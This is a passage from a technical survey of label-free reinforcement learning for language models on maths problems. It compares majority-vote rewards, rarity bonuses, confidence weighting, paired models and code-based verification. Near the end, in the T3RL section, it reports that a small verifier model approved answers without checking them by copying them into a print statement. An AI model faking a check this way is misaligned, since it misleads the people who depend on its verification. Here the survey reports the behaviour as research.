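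TTPO also scored higher with majority labels than with true answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues explain that on hard questions few rollouts match the true answer, which leaves little to distil, while some rollouts always match the majority answer. If so, the label in TTPO serves mainly to supply enough rollouts for the teacher, and its accuracy matters less.

### When the wrong answer is far ahead

The table compares how the methods treat a B rollout at the start of the running example and after the ten steps of ordinary majority voting calculated earlier.

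| Method | A at 45%, B at 30% | A at 89%, B at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | −0.9 | −2.8 |
| DDRL | Mostly left out | −1 |
| SCRL | −0.7 with a label, +0.6 without | −2.6 to −2.8 |
| RESTRAIN | About 0 | About −2.1 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Losing side of a pair | Losing side, with less caution |
| TTPO | −0.9 | −2.8 |

*Advantages calculated from the methods' formulas, leaving out SCRL's entropy term and the extra weights in RESTRAIN and TTPO. RESTRAIN's labels have weights proportional to their votes.*

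While the vote is divided, DDRL, SCRL and RESTRAIN give B some protection, PC-Dr.DPO is meant to make the whole update smaller, and TTPO's penalty doesn't protect B. Once A is far ahead, all five methods work against B. DDRL needs 16 rollouts that disagree with the label, but only about seven do, so it uses every B. Under SCRL, B can receive a negative label even though it is correct, because its share has fallen below 0.125. RESTRAIN gives nearly all of its label weight to A, and PC-Dr.DPO treats the 89% vote as reliable.

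Training moves questions from the first situation to the second, so a threshold that rejects a wrong label early may accept it later. During SCRL's training on AMC, the share of questions with an accepted label rose, which helps only when the label is right. PC-Dr.DPO collapsed on AIME 2025 with both Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as did the three methods Wang and colleagues compared it with.

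## Rewarding less common answers

Methods that give less weight to unreliable votes no longer protect a correct minority answer once a wrong answer has a large lead. A second group of methods is meant to prevent any answer from gaining such a large lead. Some replace the all-or-nothing vote with a graded reward, so that a common second-place answer gets more reward than a rare error. Others add a bonus for rare answers, unusual reasoning or entropy. Most methods in this group act on the rollouts for a single question, unlike Ding's bonus for variety across a batch.

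### Grading answers by their frequency

The simplest graded reward is an answer's share of the votes. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, treat majority voting as a hard version of this reward that puts all the weight on the most common answer.

In the running example, the wrong answer A would get a reward of 0.45, the correct answer B 0.30 and each rare answer 0.01. The average reward is 0.295, so B's reward is close to average. Group normalisation gives A an advantage of +0.88, B +0.03 and the rare answers −1.6. In the simplified model with one score per answer, a step of size 1 then moves A to 55% and B to 25%, compared with 61% and 19% under ordinary TTRL.

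B still loses probability to A. A's rise also worsens B's position by lifting the average reward to 0.37, well above B's new share. Grading therefore slows the sharpening without stopping it.

### DARE: frequency, confidence and rarity

Du and colleagues based DARE (Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation) on the argument that a vote discards information about the losing answers. For each question, DARE works as follows.

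1. Count the rollouts $n$ that give each answer, out of $M$ in total, and compute their average token entropy, $u$.
2. Divide $n$ by $u$ and rescale the results to sum to one. This is the base reward, which favours answers that are common and confidently written.
3. Add a bonus of $\alpha(1-n/M)(1-u)$, which is largest for rare answers with low entropy. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.
4. Remove answers whose base reward is below a threshold, recompute the rewards and update the model with GRPO.

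In their example with seven wrong rollouts and four correct ones, the correct answer earns 0.24 before the bonus, instead of zero.

The bonus does less than its formula suggests. If every answer has the same entropy, the total reward is

$$r=\alpha(1-u)+\big[1-\alpha(1-u)\big]\frac{n}{M}$$

Group normalisation removes both the added constant and the positive factor in front of $n/M$, so the advantages are the same as without the bonus. The bonus changes the advantages only when some answers have lower entropy than others.

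Removing rare answers can also penalise a correct runner-up. Suppose the removal leaves 29 rollouts with answer A and 19 with the correct answer B. When a group has only two distinct rewards, normalisation preserves which one is larger but not the size of the gap. If A's reward is larger, each B rollout gets an advantage of −1.2, the same as in an ordinary vote between the two.

B can receive the higher reward if its rollouts have lower entropy. With the average entropies that Yan and colleagues measured for correct and incorrect responses, this would require $\alpha$ above about 0.25 on AIME 2024 and above 0.94 on MATH-500. DARE therefore depends on the model being more confident in correct answers, and it can favour a wrong answer that the model writes confidently.

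The results fit this analysis:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-1.7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 15.8 | 47.3 | 24.0 | 52.9 |
| Graded reward | 16.6 | 48.0 | 24.7 | 53.8 |
| Graded, with the bonus | 17.2 | 48.1 | 24.3 | 54.9 |
| Graded, without rare answers | 17.5 | 49.3 | 25.6 | 54.8 |
| Full DARE | 19.8 | 50.2 | 26.3 | 55.7 |

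*Pass@1 in per cent, from Du and colleagues.*

Grading alone adds less than a point to TTRL, and the bonus alone changes the graded scores by −0.4 to +1.1 points. The full method gains 2.3 to 4.0 points over TTRL, and the largest gain is about one more AIME problem solved. Du and colleagues report only pass@1, so we can't tell whether DARE keeps more correct answers among the samples.

### ETTRL: branching where the model is uncertain

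*ETTRL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy both to sample the rollouts and to adjust the advantages. The method samples 12 complete responses to a question and finds the two tokens in each where the model was most uncertain. It then samples two new continuations from each of those points, which gives 60 rollouts in all. Because each continuation reuses the text before it, the 60 rollouts need about 60% of the tokens that 60 separate responses would.

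Reusing one beginning for several responses saves work but makes their votes less independent. A mistake before the first branching point appears in all five responses that share that beginning, so the wrong answer it leads to can receive five votes. Du and colleagues proved that majority rewards are biased when responses share a factor of this kind.

Liu and colleagues tested two changes to the advantages. One limits every advantage to between −2 and +2. In a large group, this affects only vote shares below 20% or above 80%, and it weakens the average update by 30% at vote shares of 10% and 90%. The other scales up the advantages of low-entropy responses by up to 20% and scales down those of high-entropy responses by up to 20%. Because this also applies to negative advantages, a correct answer that lost the vote gets a larger penalty if the model generated it with high confidence.

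| Model and benchmark | TTRL | Branching | Limited advantages | Entropy-scaled advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.0 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 73.0 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.9 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 63.7 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 61.3 |

*Pass@1 in per cent, from Liu and colleagues.*

With branching, the Llama model solved about two more problems on AIME 2024 but lost 4.2 points on MATH-500. Liu and colleagues give no pass@k scores, so it's unclear whether the extra variety in sampling remains after training. They found that a high sampling temperature could cause training with branching to collapse, and that the best limits for the advantages differed between models and datasets.

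### EVOL-RL: rewarding unusual reasoning

In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) still judge answers by majority vote but also reward variety in the reasoning. Their method, EVOL-RL, converts each rollout's reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. A rollout counts as novel if its reasoning differs from that of the others on its side of the vote (majority or minority) and has no near-duplicate in the whole group.

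Rollouts that match the majority answer receive a reward between 0.5 and 1, and the others receive one between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, rollouts with more novel reasoning receive higher rewards. A minority answer therefore always receives a lower reward than the majority answer, however novel its reasoning.

In the running example, suppose novelty is spread evenly within each range. The advantage of a B rollout then lies between about −1.2 and −0.6, compared with −0.9 under ordinary TTRL. If the B rollouts all solve the problem in much the same way, their similarity to one another lowers their advantages toward −1.2.

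The novelty reward has the most influence in groups where every rollout gives the same answer, where ordinary GRPO makes no update. The rollouts still differ in novelty, and dividing by the small standard deviation of their rewards turns those differences into full-sized advantages. The resulting update favours less common ways of reaching the shared answer, and may also restore some variety in the answers.

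EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. A looser upper clipping limit lets rare rollouts with large advantages gain more probability before the clipping stops them. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on the AIME 2024 questions:

| Benchmark | Before training | TTRL | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 20.6 / 40.9 |
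| AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 17.1 / 42.0 |
| AMC | 39.3 / 75.2 | 43.6 / 65.8 | 49.9 / 80.9 |
| MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 73.8 / 84.5 | 79.6 / 93.6 |

*Pass@1 / pass@16 in per cent, from Zhou and colleagues.*

After TTRL, the model solved five AIME 2024 problems on every attempt and the other 25 on none, so its pass@1 and pass@16 scores are equal. EVOL-RL raised both scores on all four benchmarks. Across two model sizes, three training sets and five benchmarks, it beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points on pass@1 and 11.8 on pass@16. However, when Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on AIME 2024, its pass@16 on those questions fell slightly, from 39.4% to 38.1%.

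The novelty reward accounts for only part of the gain. When Zhou and colleagues removed it from the run in the table, pass@16 on AIME 2024 fell from 40.9% to 35.6%, still more than twice TTRL's score. Removing the looser clipping limit lowered it to 26.7%. Novelty mattered more when the model was trained on MATH-500. In that case, pass@16 on AIME 2024 fell from 43.2% to 27.0% without the novelty reward and to 31.8% without the looser limit.

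Zhou and colleagues also prove that a small bonus for variety makes the best possible model use every type of correct solution. The proof assumes that the reward identifies correct solutions, so it doesn't cover cases where the majority answer is wrong.

### Three regimes of exploration

How strong must a bonus be to prevent collapse? Hwang and Hwang studied this for a single problem, using the average updates to a model with one score per answer. They looked for stable states, to which the probabilities return after a small disturbance. The result depends on the strength of exploration, their term for anything that keeps the probabilities spread out:

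- When exploration is weak, only collapsed states are stable, and one answer takes over.
- When exploration is strong, only spread-out states are stable, so even a collapsed model recovers.
- In between, both kinds of state can be stable, and the starting probabilities decide the outcome.

They prove exact boundaries for one case, in which the reward is an answer's probability and a pull of strength $c$ draws all $n$ answers towards equal probability. Suppose one answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally. The reward and the pull balance when

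$$c=\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

With ten answers, one answer takes over if $c$ is below 0.1, and no answer can stay ahead if $c$ is above 0.278. At $c=0.2$, a leading answer that starts at 20% falls back to an equal share, while one that starts at 30% rises to 76%. Below 50%, stopping a leading answer requires a stronger pull the further ahead it is, so collapse is easiest to prevent early in training.

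For the majority reward without group normalisation, calculations with ten answers and 16 rollouts give boundaries of 0.363 and 0.766. The KL penalty in TTRL has a similar effect, pulling the trained model towards the original, but its coefficient of 0.001 is less than 1/300 of the lower boundary. A higher sampling temperature doesn't count as exploration in this theory, because it changes only how fast the model collapses.

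### Where the bonus enters the calculation

The bonus Hwang and Hwang tested gives each rollout $-\ln(N/G)$, where $N$ of the group's $G$ rollouts share its answer. Mohri and colleagues show that this reward follows from maximising the entropy of the answers. They also derive an alternative, $1-N/G$, which stays below 1 even for an answer that appears once in a very large group.

Near collapse, nearly every group that produces an update contains $G-1$ copies of the leading answer and one other answer. If the program adds the bonus, multiplied by a coefficient $c_b$, to the majority reward, the leading answer gets

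$$1+c_b\log\frac{G}{G-1}$$

and the other answer gets $c_b\log G$. The other answer has the larger total, and so gains probability, when

$$c_b>\frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

Group normalisation doesn't change this threshold, because it rescales the reward and the bonus together. But it does mean that, in these groups, a bonus below the threshold has no effect on the advantages, while a bonus above it reverses their signs.

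If the program instead adds the bonus after the division, the vote increasingly outweighs the bonus as agreement grows. The division multiplies the vote's push by $1/\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, which rises from 2 at an even split to 4.1 when 15 of 16 rollouts agree and 8.1 when 63 of 64 agree, but it leaves the bonus unchanged.

| Group size | Bonus before the division | Bonus after, to prevent collapse | Bonus after, to undo collapse |
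|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.38–1.45 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.94–1.07 | 1.53 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.71–0.88 | 1.67 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.57–0.78 | 1.95 |

*Smallest coefficients that work, from Hwang and Hwang. The ranges run from problems with unlimited possible answers to problems with ten.*

Preventing collapse takes a coefficient about two to three times as large when the bonus is added after the division than when it is added before. Undoing a collapse takes a coefficient up to eight times as large, because the division enlarges the vote's effect most when nearly all the rollouts agree.

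These thresholds were calculated rather than proved, unlike the boundaries for the simpler reward. They apply only when one answer leads and all the others are equally likely, which excludes cases with a strong runner-up such as B. Near collapse, they show only whether the leader gains or loses probability on average.

Hwang and Hwang checked the thresholds on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered each of 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. For all four group sizes and both placements, every run from a spread-out start collapsed at 80% of the predicted coefficient, and none collapsed at about 120%. With 16 rollouts and a coefficient of 0.46 before the division, the leading letter was predicted to settle at 69%, and it averaged 68% and 70% in the two runs. If the other nine letters share the rest equally, each has about 3.5% and would appear at least once in 32 samples about two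 thirds of the time.

### More correct answers, less often

Hwang and Hwang's runs on 128 MATH-500 problems are closer to ordinary TTRL because the model writes full solutions. The initial majority was wrong on half of the problems. The runs use groups of eight, for which the predicted threshold is 0.51 before the division.

| Training | Problems collapsed | Pass@1 | Majority of 32 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
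| None | 0 | 35.4 | 53.7 | 81.6 |
| Majority vote | 73 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 56.1 |
| Bonus of 0.6 before the division | 1 | 36.5 | 51.8 | 71.0 |
| Bonus of 0.6 after the division | 72 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 57.2 |
| Bonus of 1.2 after the division | 48 | 48.1 | 53.1 | 64.1 |
| Bonus of 1.45 after the division | 13 | 40.4 | 47.9 | 70.8 |

*Per cent, averaged over three to six runs. The collapsed share leaves out problems that were nearly unanimous at the start or had too few readable answers.*

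The same coefficient of 0.6 prevented nearly all of the collapse before the division but almost none after it. Preventing collapse kept at least one of the 32 samples correct on many more problems, but pass@1 was 11.6 points lower than with majority voting alone. When the majority answer is right, the bonus makes the model give it less often.

On these problems, the bonus limited the damage from training, but the model still scored only about one point higher on pass@1 than before training, and more than ten points lower on pass@32. When a separate scoring model chose the best of 32 responses, accuracy was 56.9%, down from 60.3% before training.

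More exploration makes the trade-off between pass@32 and pass@1 steeper. With a bonus of 0.8 before the division, pass@32 rose to 76.2% but pass@1 fell to 24.3% in two runs, and a third run stopped giving answers in a readable form. A bonus after the division can also work if it is strong enough. At 1.2, it gave a higher pass@32 than majority voting and the same pass@1, although about half of the problems still collapsed.

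### Why a bonus cannot choose the right answer

Hwang and Hwang prove that, however strongly training rewards less common answers, an answer that starts out more likely than another stays more likely throughout training if the average update treats all answers alike. Treating them alike means that swapping the names of two answers would only swap their updates.

To overtake A, B would first have to become equally probable. The rule would then treat the two identically, so they would stay equal. Running the same equations backwards shows that they must also have been equal before, which contradicts A's initial lead. The theorem holds for majority and graded rewards, with or without group normalisation, combined with an entropy bonus, a rarity bonus or a pull towards equal probabilities.

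In the running example, such a bonus can keep B among the samples, but on average it can't move B ahead of A. It can even increase the penalty on B. Take a group of 16 with seven As, five Bs and four different strays, and add a rarity bonus with a coefficient of 0.4 before the division:

| Answer | Majority vote | Majority vote with rarity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | +1.13 | +0.87 |
| B (correct) | −0.88 | −1.44 |
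| Each stray | −0.88 | +0.28 |

B loses the vote, and it is too common to earn much of the bonus, so most of the benefit goes to the strays.

The theorem describes average updates on one isolated problem, so chance variation in the votes and updates from other problems can still reverse the order. The theorem also doesn't cover DARE and EVOL-RL, because they can give two equally common answers different rewards if the responses differ in entropy or novelty.

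These exceptions may explain why EVOL-RL raised pass@1 and pass@16 together while the rarity bonus raised one and lowered the other. The experiments also used different problems. Majority voting didn't improve majority accuracy on the problems Hwang and Hwang selected, so their bonus had few improved votes to preserve. A direct comparison would need to run both methods on the same model and problems, and count how often each turned a wrong majority into a right one.

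## Using evidence other than the vote

Nothing computed from the votes alone, including a bonus for rare answers, can distinguish a large wrong majority from a large right one. Several methods therefore add other evidence, such as the model's own confidence or the output of a program. The more this evidence depends on the model's preferences, the more likely it is to favour the same wrong answer.

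The evidence also has to outweigh the votes. Suppose a method gives every rollout a weight and adds up the weights behind each answer. The correct answer B then overtakes the wrong answer A when

$$\frac{w_B}{w_A}>\frac{n_A}{n_B}$$

where $n$ is an answer's number of votes and $w$ the average weight of its rollouts. In the running example, with A at 45% and B at 30%, each B rollout needs 1.5 times the weight of an A rollout. After the ten steps of majority voting calculated earlier, which took A to 89% and B to 4%, it needs about 22 times the weight.

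### Confidence and self-reflection

The most readily available extra evidence is the model's confidence in its own output. Weiqin Wang, Yile Wang and colleagues (2026) use it to weight the votes in *Beyond Majority Voting*. Their method, SCOPE, gives each token a confidence score. According to the 2025 version of the paper, it averages these scores within each reasoning step and then across the steps, so a short, low-confidence step counts as much as a long, high-confidence one.

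SCOPE also gives different rollouts different labels. According to *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026), it divides the rollouts into subgroups of equal size and labels each subgroup by a confidence-weighted vote over a random sample drawn with replacement from the whole group. If each sample contained 16 rollouts and confidence made no difference, B would win in about a quarter of the subgroups. Rollouts in those subgroups that answered B would earn a reward, but A would still win in most subgroups.

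Weiqin Wang and colleagues report relative improvements of 13.1% on AIME 2025 and 8.1% on AMC. A relative gain of 13.1% would raise a score of 20% to 22.6%.

Confidence can overturn a wrong majority only if the model is clearly more confident when it is right. In the first study of self-consistency, PaLM was not clearly more confident in its correct answers. Training can also weaken this signal, because the model should become more confident in any answer that keeps winning the vote, including a wrong one.

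Another paper titled *Beyond Majority Voting*, by Wu, Tan and colleagues, uses the model to judge the answers. Their method, SR-TTRL, picks one rollout for each distinct answer and summarises its reasoning. The model then compares the summaries and chooses the most plausible one, whose answer becomes the label.

An answer with one vote is judged on the same terms as an answer with sixty, so any lead can be overturned. Even after the ten steps of majority voting, B would appear at least once in about 93% of groups of 64. But the model that judges the answers is the same one that produces A most often, and it may repeat the mistake it made while solving the problem. It also has to reject many wrong answers, since a typical group of 64 at the start of the running example contains about 14 distinct answers. A random choice among them would be right only 7% of the time.

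SR-TTRL raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 29.1% to 55.8%. That is 9.1 points above TTRL, or nearly three more problems solved. Wu, Tan and colleagues also report much more accurate labels. The implied TTRL score of 46.7% is the same as the one Zuo and colleagues published, so it may not come from a matched run.

Other methods train the model to judge answers better, and *TRUER* describes two of them. CoVerRL trains one model to both solve problems and verify solutions, using the majority answers to create verification examples. TTRL-CoCoV trains the verifier on problems with confident majorities, then uses it to choose labels for the rest. Both could improve labels where the vote is split, but training on a confident wrong majority would teach the verifier to accept the mistake.

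### When a minority wins in CoRE

CoRE measures agreement in the reasoning as well as in the answer. It links every pair of rollouts that give the same answer, with a stronger link when their texts share more wording. All rollouts start with equal weight, and CoRE repeatedly moves weight towards those with the most support until one answer has all of it.

At the start, a rollout gets support from each of the others with the same answer. With $n$ rollouts and an average link strength of $c$, that support is proportional to $c(n-1)$. A correct answer with $n$ votes therefore beats a wrong one with $m$ votes when

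$$c_{\text{correct}}>\frac{m-1}{n-1}\,c_{\text{wrong}}$$

With 30 wrong votes and 10 correct ones, the ratio is 29/9, so the correct rollouts must be about 3.2 times as coherent as the wrong ones.

CoRE compares texts by their four-character sequences, and with its settings, the formula gives two rollouts with the same answer a link strength between 0.55 and 1. One answer can therefore be at most about 1.8 times as coherent as another, so coherence alone can't overturn a majority of 30 to 10.

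Coherence is also a doubtful sign of correctness. The original argument for voting was that correct solutions can reach the same answer in different ways. But CoRE favours answers whose solutions resemble one another, so a systematic mistake repeated in nearly the same words would score well.

A minority of correct rollouts can win more easily if they are more confident than the wrong ones. CoRE strengthens the links between confident rollouts, which divides the threshold by $e^{\delta/0.25}$, where $\delta$ is the average log-probability per token of the correct rollouts minus that of the wrong ones. For 10 correct rollouts to overturn 30 wrong ones at equal coherence, $\delta$ must be at least 0.29, which means the typical token probability is about a third higher in the correct rollouts. *CoRE* reports a confidence gap that would lower the threshold from 3.2 to about 0.9. If the wrong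 rollouts are more confident, the threshold rises.

The paper checked 128 MATH problems of the second-hardest level, with 64 rollouts each from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. CoRE corrected 10 of the wrong majorities (29%) and replaced 4 correct majorities with wrong answers. In most of the corrected cases, the majority "answer" was empty or repetitive output. On one problem, five such rollouts outvoted two that gave the correct answer, 83. Leaving unreadable answers out of the vote, as Shafayat and colleagues' program does, could fix some of these cases without CoRE.

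A geometry problem is better evidence for the links. Fourteen rollouts answered 35° and eight gave the correct answer, 75°, and the two groups had almost equal confidence. A plain vote, a confidence-weighted vote and coherence alone all chose 35°, while the full method chose 75°. This was the only one of the 128 problems where the full method succeeded and all three simpler methods failed.

Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. Confidence alone gave about 20.5 points and coherence alone about 19.5. CoRE's advantage over majority voting is small, but it needs no extra rollouts or models. In some cases CoRE did worse than majority voting. On AIME 2024, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 42.8% with CoRE and 46.7% with majority voting.

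### Another wording or a slower teacher

The methods so far take all their evidence from one model's answers to one question. In the first version of the method in *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a larger model rewrites every training question without changing its meaning. The model being trained answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other.

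Rewording a question helps if the mistake depends on its phrasing. If A is the most common answer to both wordings, both votes reinforce it. If A is the most common answer to the original wording and B is the most common answer to the new one, swapping the majority answers trains the model towards B on the original and towards A on the new one. This gives B a chance to win, but it doesn't show that B is correct.

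The second version takes the labels from a teacher, a slowly changing average of the model's past parameters. At first, each step moves the teacher about 1% of the way towards the current model, and later steps move it less. The teacher generates its own rollouts for the vote, so a rollout no longer helps choose the label used to reward it. But the teacher starts as a copy of the model and usually chooses A too. The teacher mainly slows the feedback, because a change in the model takes many steps to affect the labels. The third version combines the teacher with the rewritten questions.

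| Model and training set | Majority vote | Rewritten questions | Slow teacher | Both | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 79.8 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 78.6 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 81.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 77.4 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO | 73.4 | 73.8 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 46.8 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 51.6 | 47.0 |
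| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO | 42.8 | 46.0 | 49.8 | 48.6 | 49.4 |

*Scores on MATH-500 in per cent, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Training with rewritten questions alone stayed stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO, while training with the slow teacher stayed stable on both. The teacher needs to change during training, because freezing it at the original model lowered these scores by 1.6 to 4.8 points.

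Part of the benefit of rewriting comes from having more training questions. When Qwen3-8B-Base trained on both wordings of each MATH question, with each wording keeping its own majority label, it scored 80.2% on MATH-500 and 93.5% on GSM8K. Exchanging labels between the wordings raised these scores to 81.2% and 93.7%. Both versions use more compute than ordinary voting because each question needs a second set of rollouts.

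### Two models that label each other

Two separately trained models are less likely to make the same mistake than two copies of one model. In Yang, Bian and colleagues' *Co-RL* (2026), two models answer the same questions, and each learns from the other's majority answers. The models share no parameters, so a model's vote affects its own labels only through its effect on the other model.

The paper works out what happens on a single question, treating all wrong answers as one. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two models' probabilities of giving the correct answer, and let $V(p)$ be the probability that a vote among rollouts with success rate $p$ is correct. With equal learning rates, the probabilities change at the rates

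$$\dot p_1=q(p_1)\,\big[2V(p_2)-1\big],\qquad \dot p_2=q(p_2)\,\big[2V(p_1)-1\big]$$

where $q$ is positive and has the same value at $p$ and $1-p$. Each model moves towards the correct answer if the other is right more than half the time, and away from it otherwise.

Suppose the first model is right 90% of the time and the second 20%. The second model's accuracy rises while the first's falls. Because $q$ is symmetric, rising from 20% to an even split mirrors falling from 80% to an even split. The first model starts further away, at 90%, so the second reaches an even split first. Both votes then favour the correct answer, and both models converge on it.

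Yang, Bian and colleagues prove that, in general, both models end up right if $p_1+p_2$ is greater than 1 and wrong if it is less than 1.

| Chance of a correct answer | Each model trained on its own vote | Each trained on the other's vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | One right, one wrong | Both right |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | Both wrong | Both wrong |

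The paper illustrates the benefit with the first row. If the models swap roles on half of the questions, each ends at 50% accuracy when trained alone and at 100% when trained together. With the probabilities in the second row, training together would reduce accuracy from 50% to zero. A second model can therefore overturn correct majorities as well as wrong ones.

In the third row, the models share an error. Each gives the other the wrong label, so the feedback continues through two models instead of one.

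To see how often errors coincide, the paper compared single responses to 500 MATH problems before training. For two models from different families, such as Qwen and Llama, exactly one response was correct on 29% to 33% of the problems. For two runs of the same model or two models from one family, the figure was 19% to 25%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the same wrong answer on 1.8% of problems, while two runs of Qwen2.5-7B did so on 5.2%.

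These figures understate the overlap between majority votes. Suppose two models each give the same wrong answer 45% of the time. If each model responds once, both will give that answer only about 20% of the time, but both majority votes will usually choose it.

In the main experiments, the paired models came from different families, and one of them trained on rewritten questions. The averages cover seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science:

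| Model | Before training | Own majority vote | Co-RL | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

*Scores in per cent, from Yang, Bian and colleagues.*

Co-RL gave higher averages than training with the answer key, although all the training questions were in mathematics. On the three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B still did better with the answer key.

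The weaker model can help the stronger one. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.4% when paired with a Qwen2.5-3B that was also training, and 55.8% when it learned from a frozen Qwen2.5-3B. Across twelve runs, the gain over ordinary majority voting was larger when the two models disagreed more at the end of training. This fits the theory, though lasting disagreement may simply be a sign that a run did not collapse.

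Co-RL trains two models, which doubles the computation. For a fair comparison, the researchers trained each model separately on its own votes and pooled four responses from each model at test time. The Co-RL pairs still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher. The paper doesn't report how many wrong majorities Co-RL corrected. Co-RL also can't teach a model an answer that the model never samples.

### Running code to check an answer

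T3RL, a method from Liao and colleagues, adds evidence from a computer program. A second language model reads the question and one rollout, then writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. The model's instructions are to work from the question where possible and not to assume that the rollout is correct. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets five votes instead of one. The rest of the training is the same as in TTRL.

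A perfect verifier with this weight would overturn any majority less than five times the size of the correct minority. The real verifier is far from perfect because a language model writes the code, although Python runs it reliably. The accuracy, precision and recall that Liao and colleagues report imply that the verifier approved roughly half of the correct rollouts and a fifth of the wrong ones. Its overall accuracy of 73% is a poor guide to its quality, because most rollouts were wrong and rejecting every rollout would have been about 80% accurate.

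With those approval rates, a correct rollout in the running example has an average weight of 3 and a wrong one has an average weight of 1.8. B's total is 0.30 × 3 = 0.90 and A's is 0.45 × 1.8 = 0.81, so B narrowly wins. If the verifier approved A more than a quarter of the time, A would win. That could easily happen, since an error common enough to win the vote may also mislead the verifier.

After the ten steps of majority voting, even a perfect check would give B a total of only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for A, so the check has to take effect early. Lin and colleagues similarly criticise tool checks and confidence weighting for not accounting for how labels get worse during training.

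Liao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B show how much the check changed:

| Benchmark | Labels changed by the check | Majority of 16 before training, without and with the check | Single response after training, TTRL and T3RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.4% | 19.2 → 20.8 | 15.8 → 20.8 |
| AMC | 10.8% | 49.4 → 51.5 | 48.9 → 50.9 |
| MATH-500 | 12.9% | 65.0 → 65.5 | 73.0 → 74.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Liao and colleagues.*

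The check changed the fewest labels on AIME, where about four fifths of the majority answers were wrong before training, so it must have left most of those wrong labels unchanged. It improved the AIME vote by the equivalent of half a problem before training, while T3RL's advantage after training is one and a half problems. The effect of early corrections may have grown over repeated votes, but the TTRL scores come from the original paper rather than new runs.

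T3RL scored higher than TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Liao and colleagues stress that its relative gain increases with difficulty. In points, however, the gain on MATH-500 stopped growing at the middle level: it was 0.2 on each of the two easiest levels, 2.3 on each of the next two and 2.0 on the hardest. On easy problems the majority is usually right already, so the check has little to correct.

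Running the code accounts for about half of the five-point gain on AIME. When the verifier judged each rollout without running code, the score was 18.3%. The choice of verifier also mattered for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which scored 16.7% when it checked its own rollouts and 20.8% when a separate coding model checked them. Two other models did almost as well checking their own rollouts as they did with the separate verifier.

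A weak verifier can make the labels worse. With a half-billion-parameter verifier, T3RL scored below TTRL on all three benchmarks. The verifier often approved a rollout's answer without checking it, by copying the answer into a print statement. In other cases, its code failed to run. Discarding every unapproved rollout was less reliable than giving approved ones extra votes.

With 64 rollouts per question, checking increased the number of tokens by 61% and the training time by 26%. T3RL with 16 rollouts scored 20.0% on AIME while using 60% fewer tokens than TTRL with 64. Liao and colleagues don't report TTRL with 16 rollouts, so some of the saving may not depend on the check.

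The benefit was clearest on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The verifier turned each solution into logical constraints, and a solver checked whether those constraints were consistent. A small Qwen model solved 52.1% of the puzzles before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% after T3RL.

### Self-checking on Countdown

A model can also check its own work without running code if checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination that works can take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation.

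In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote solutions and judged each one as correct or incorrect, and that judgement was the reward. Because there was no vote, a correct solution could earn the reward even if it appeared only once. Both models reached higher accuracy than they did with a reward for confidence.

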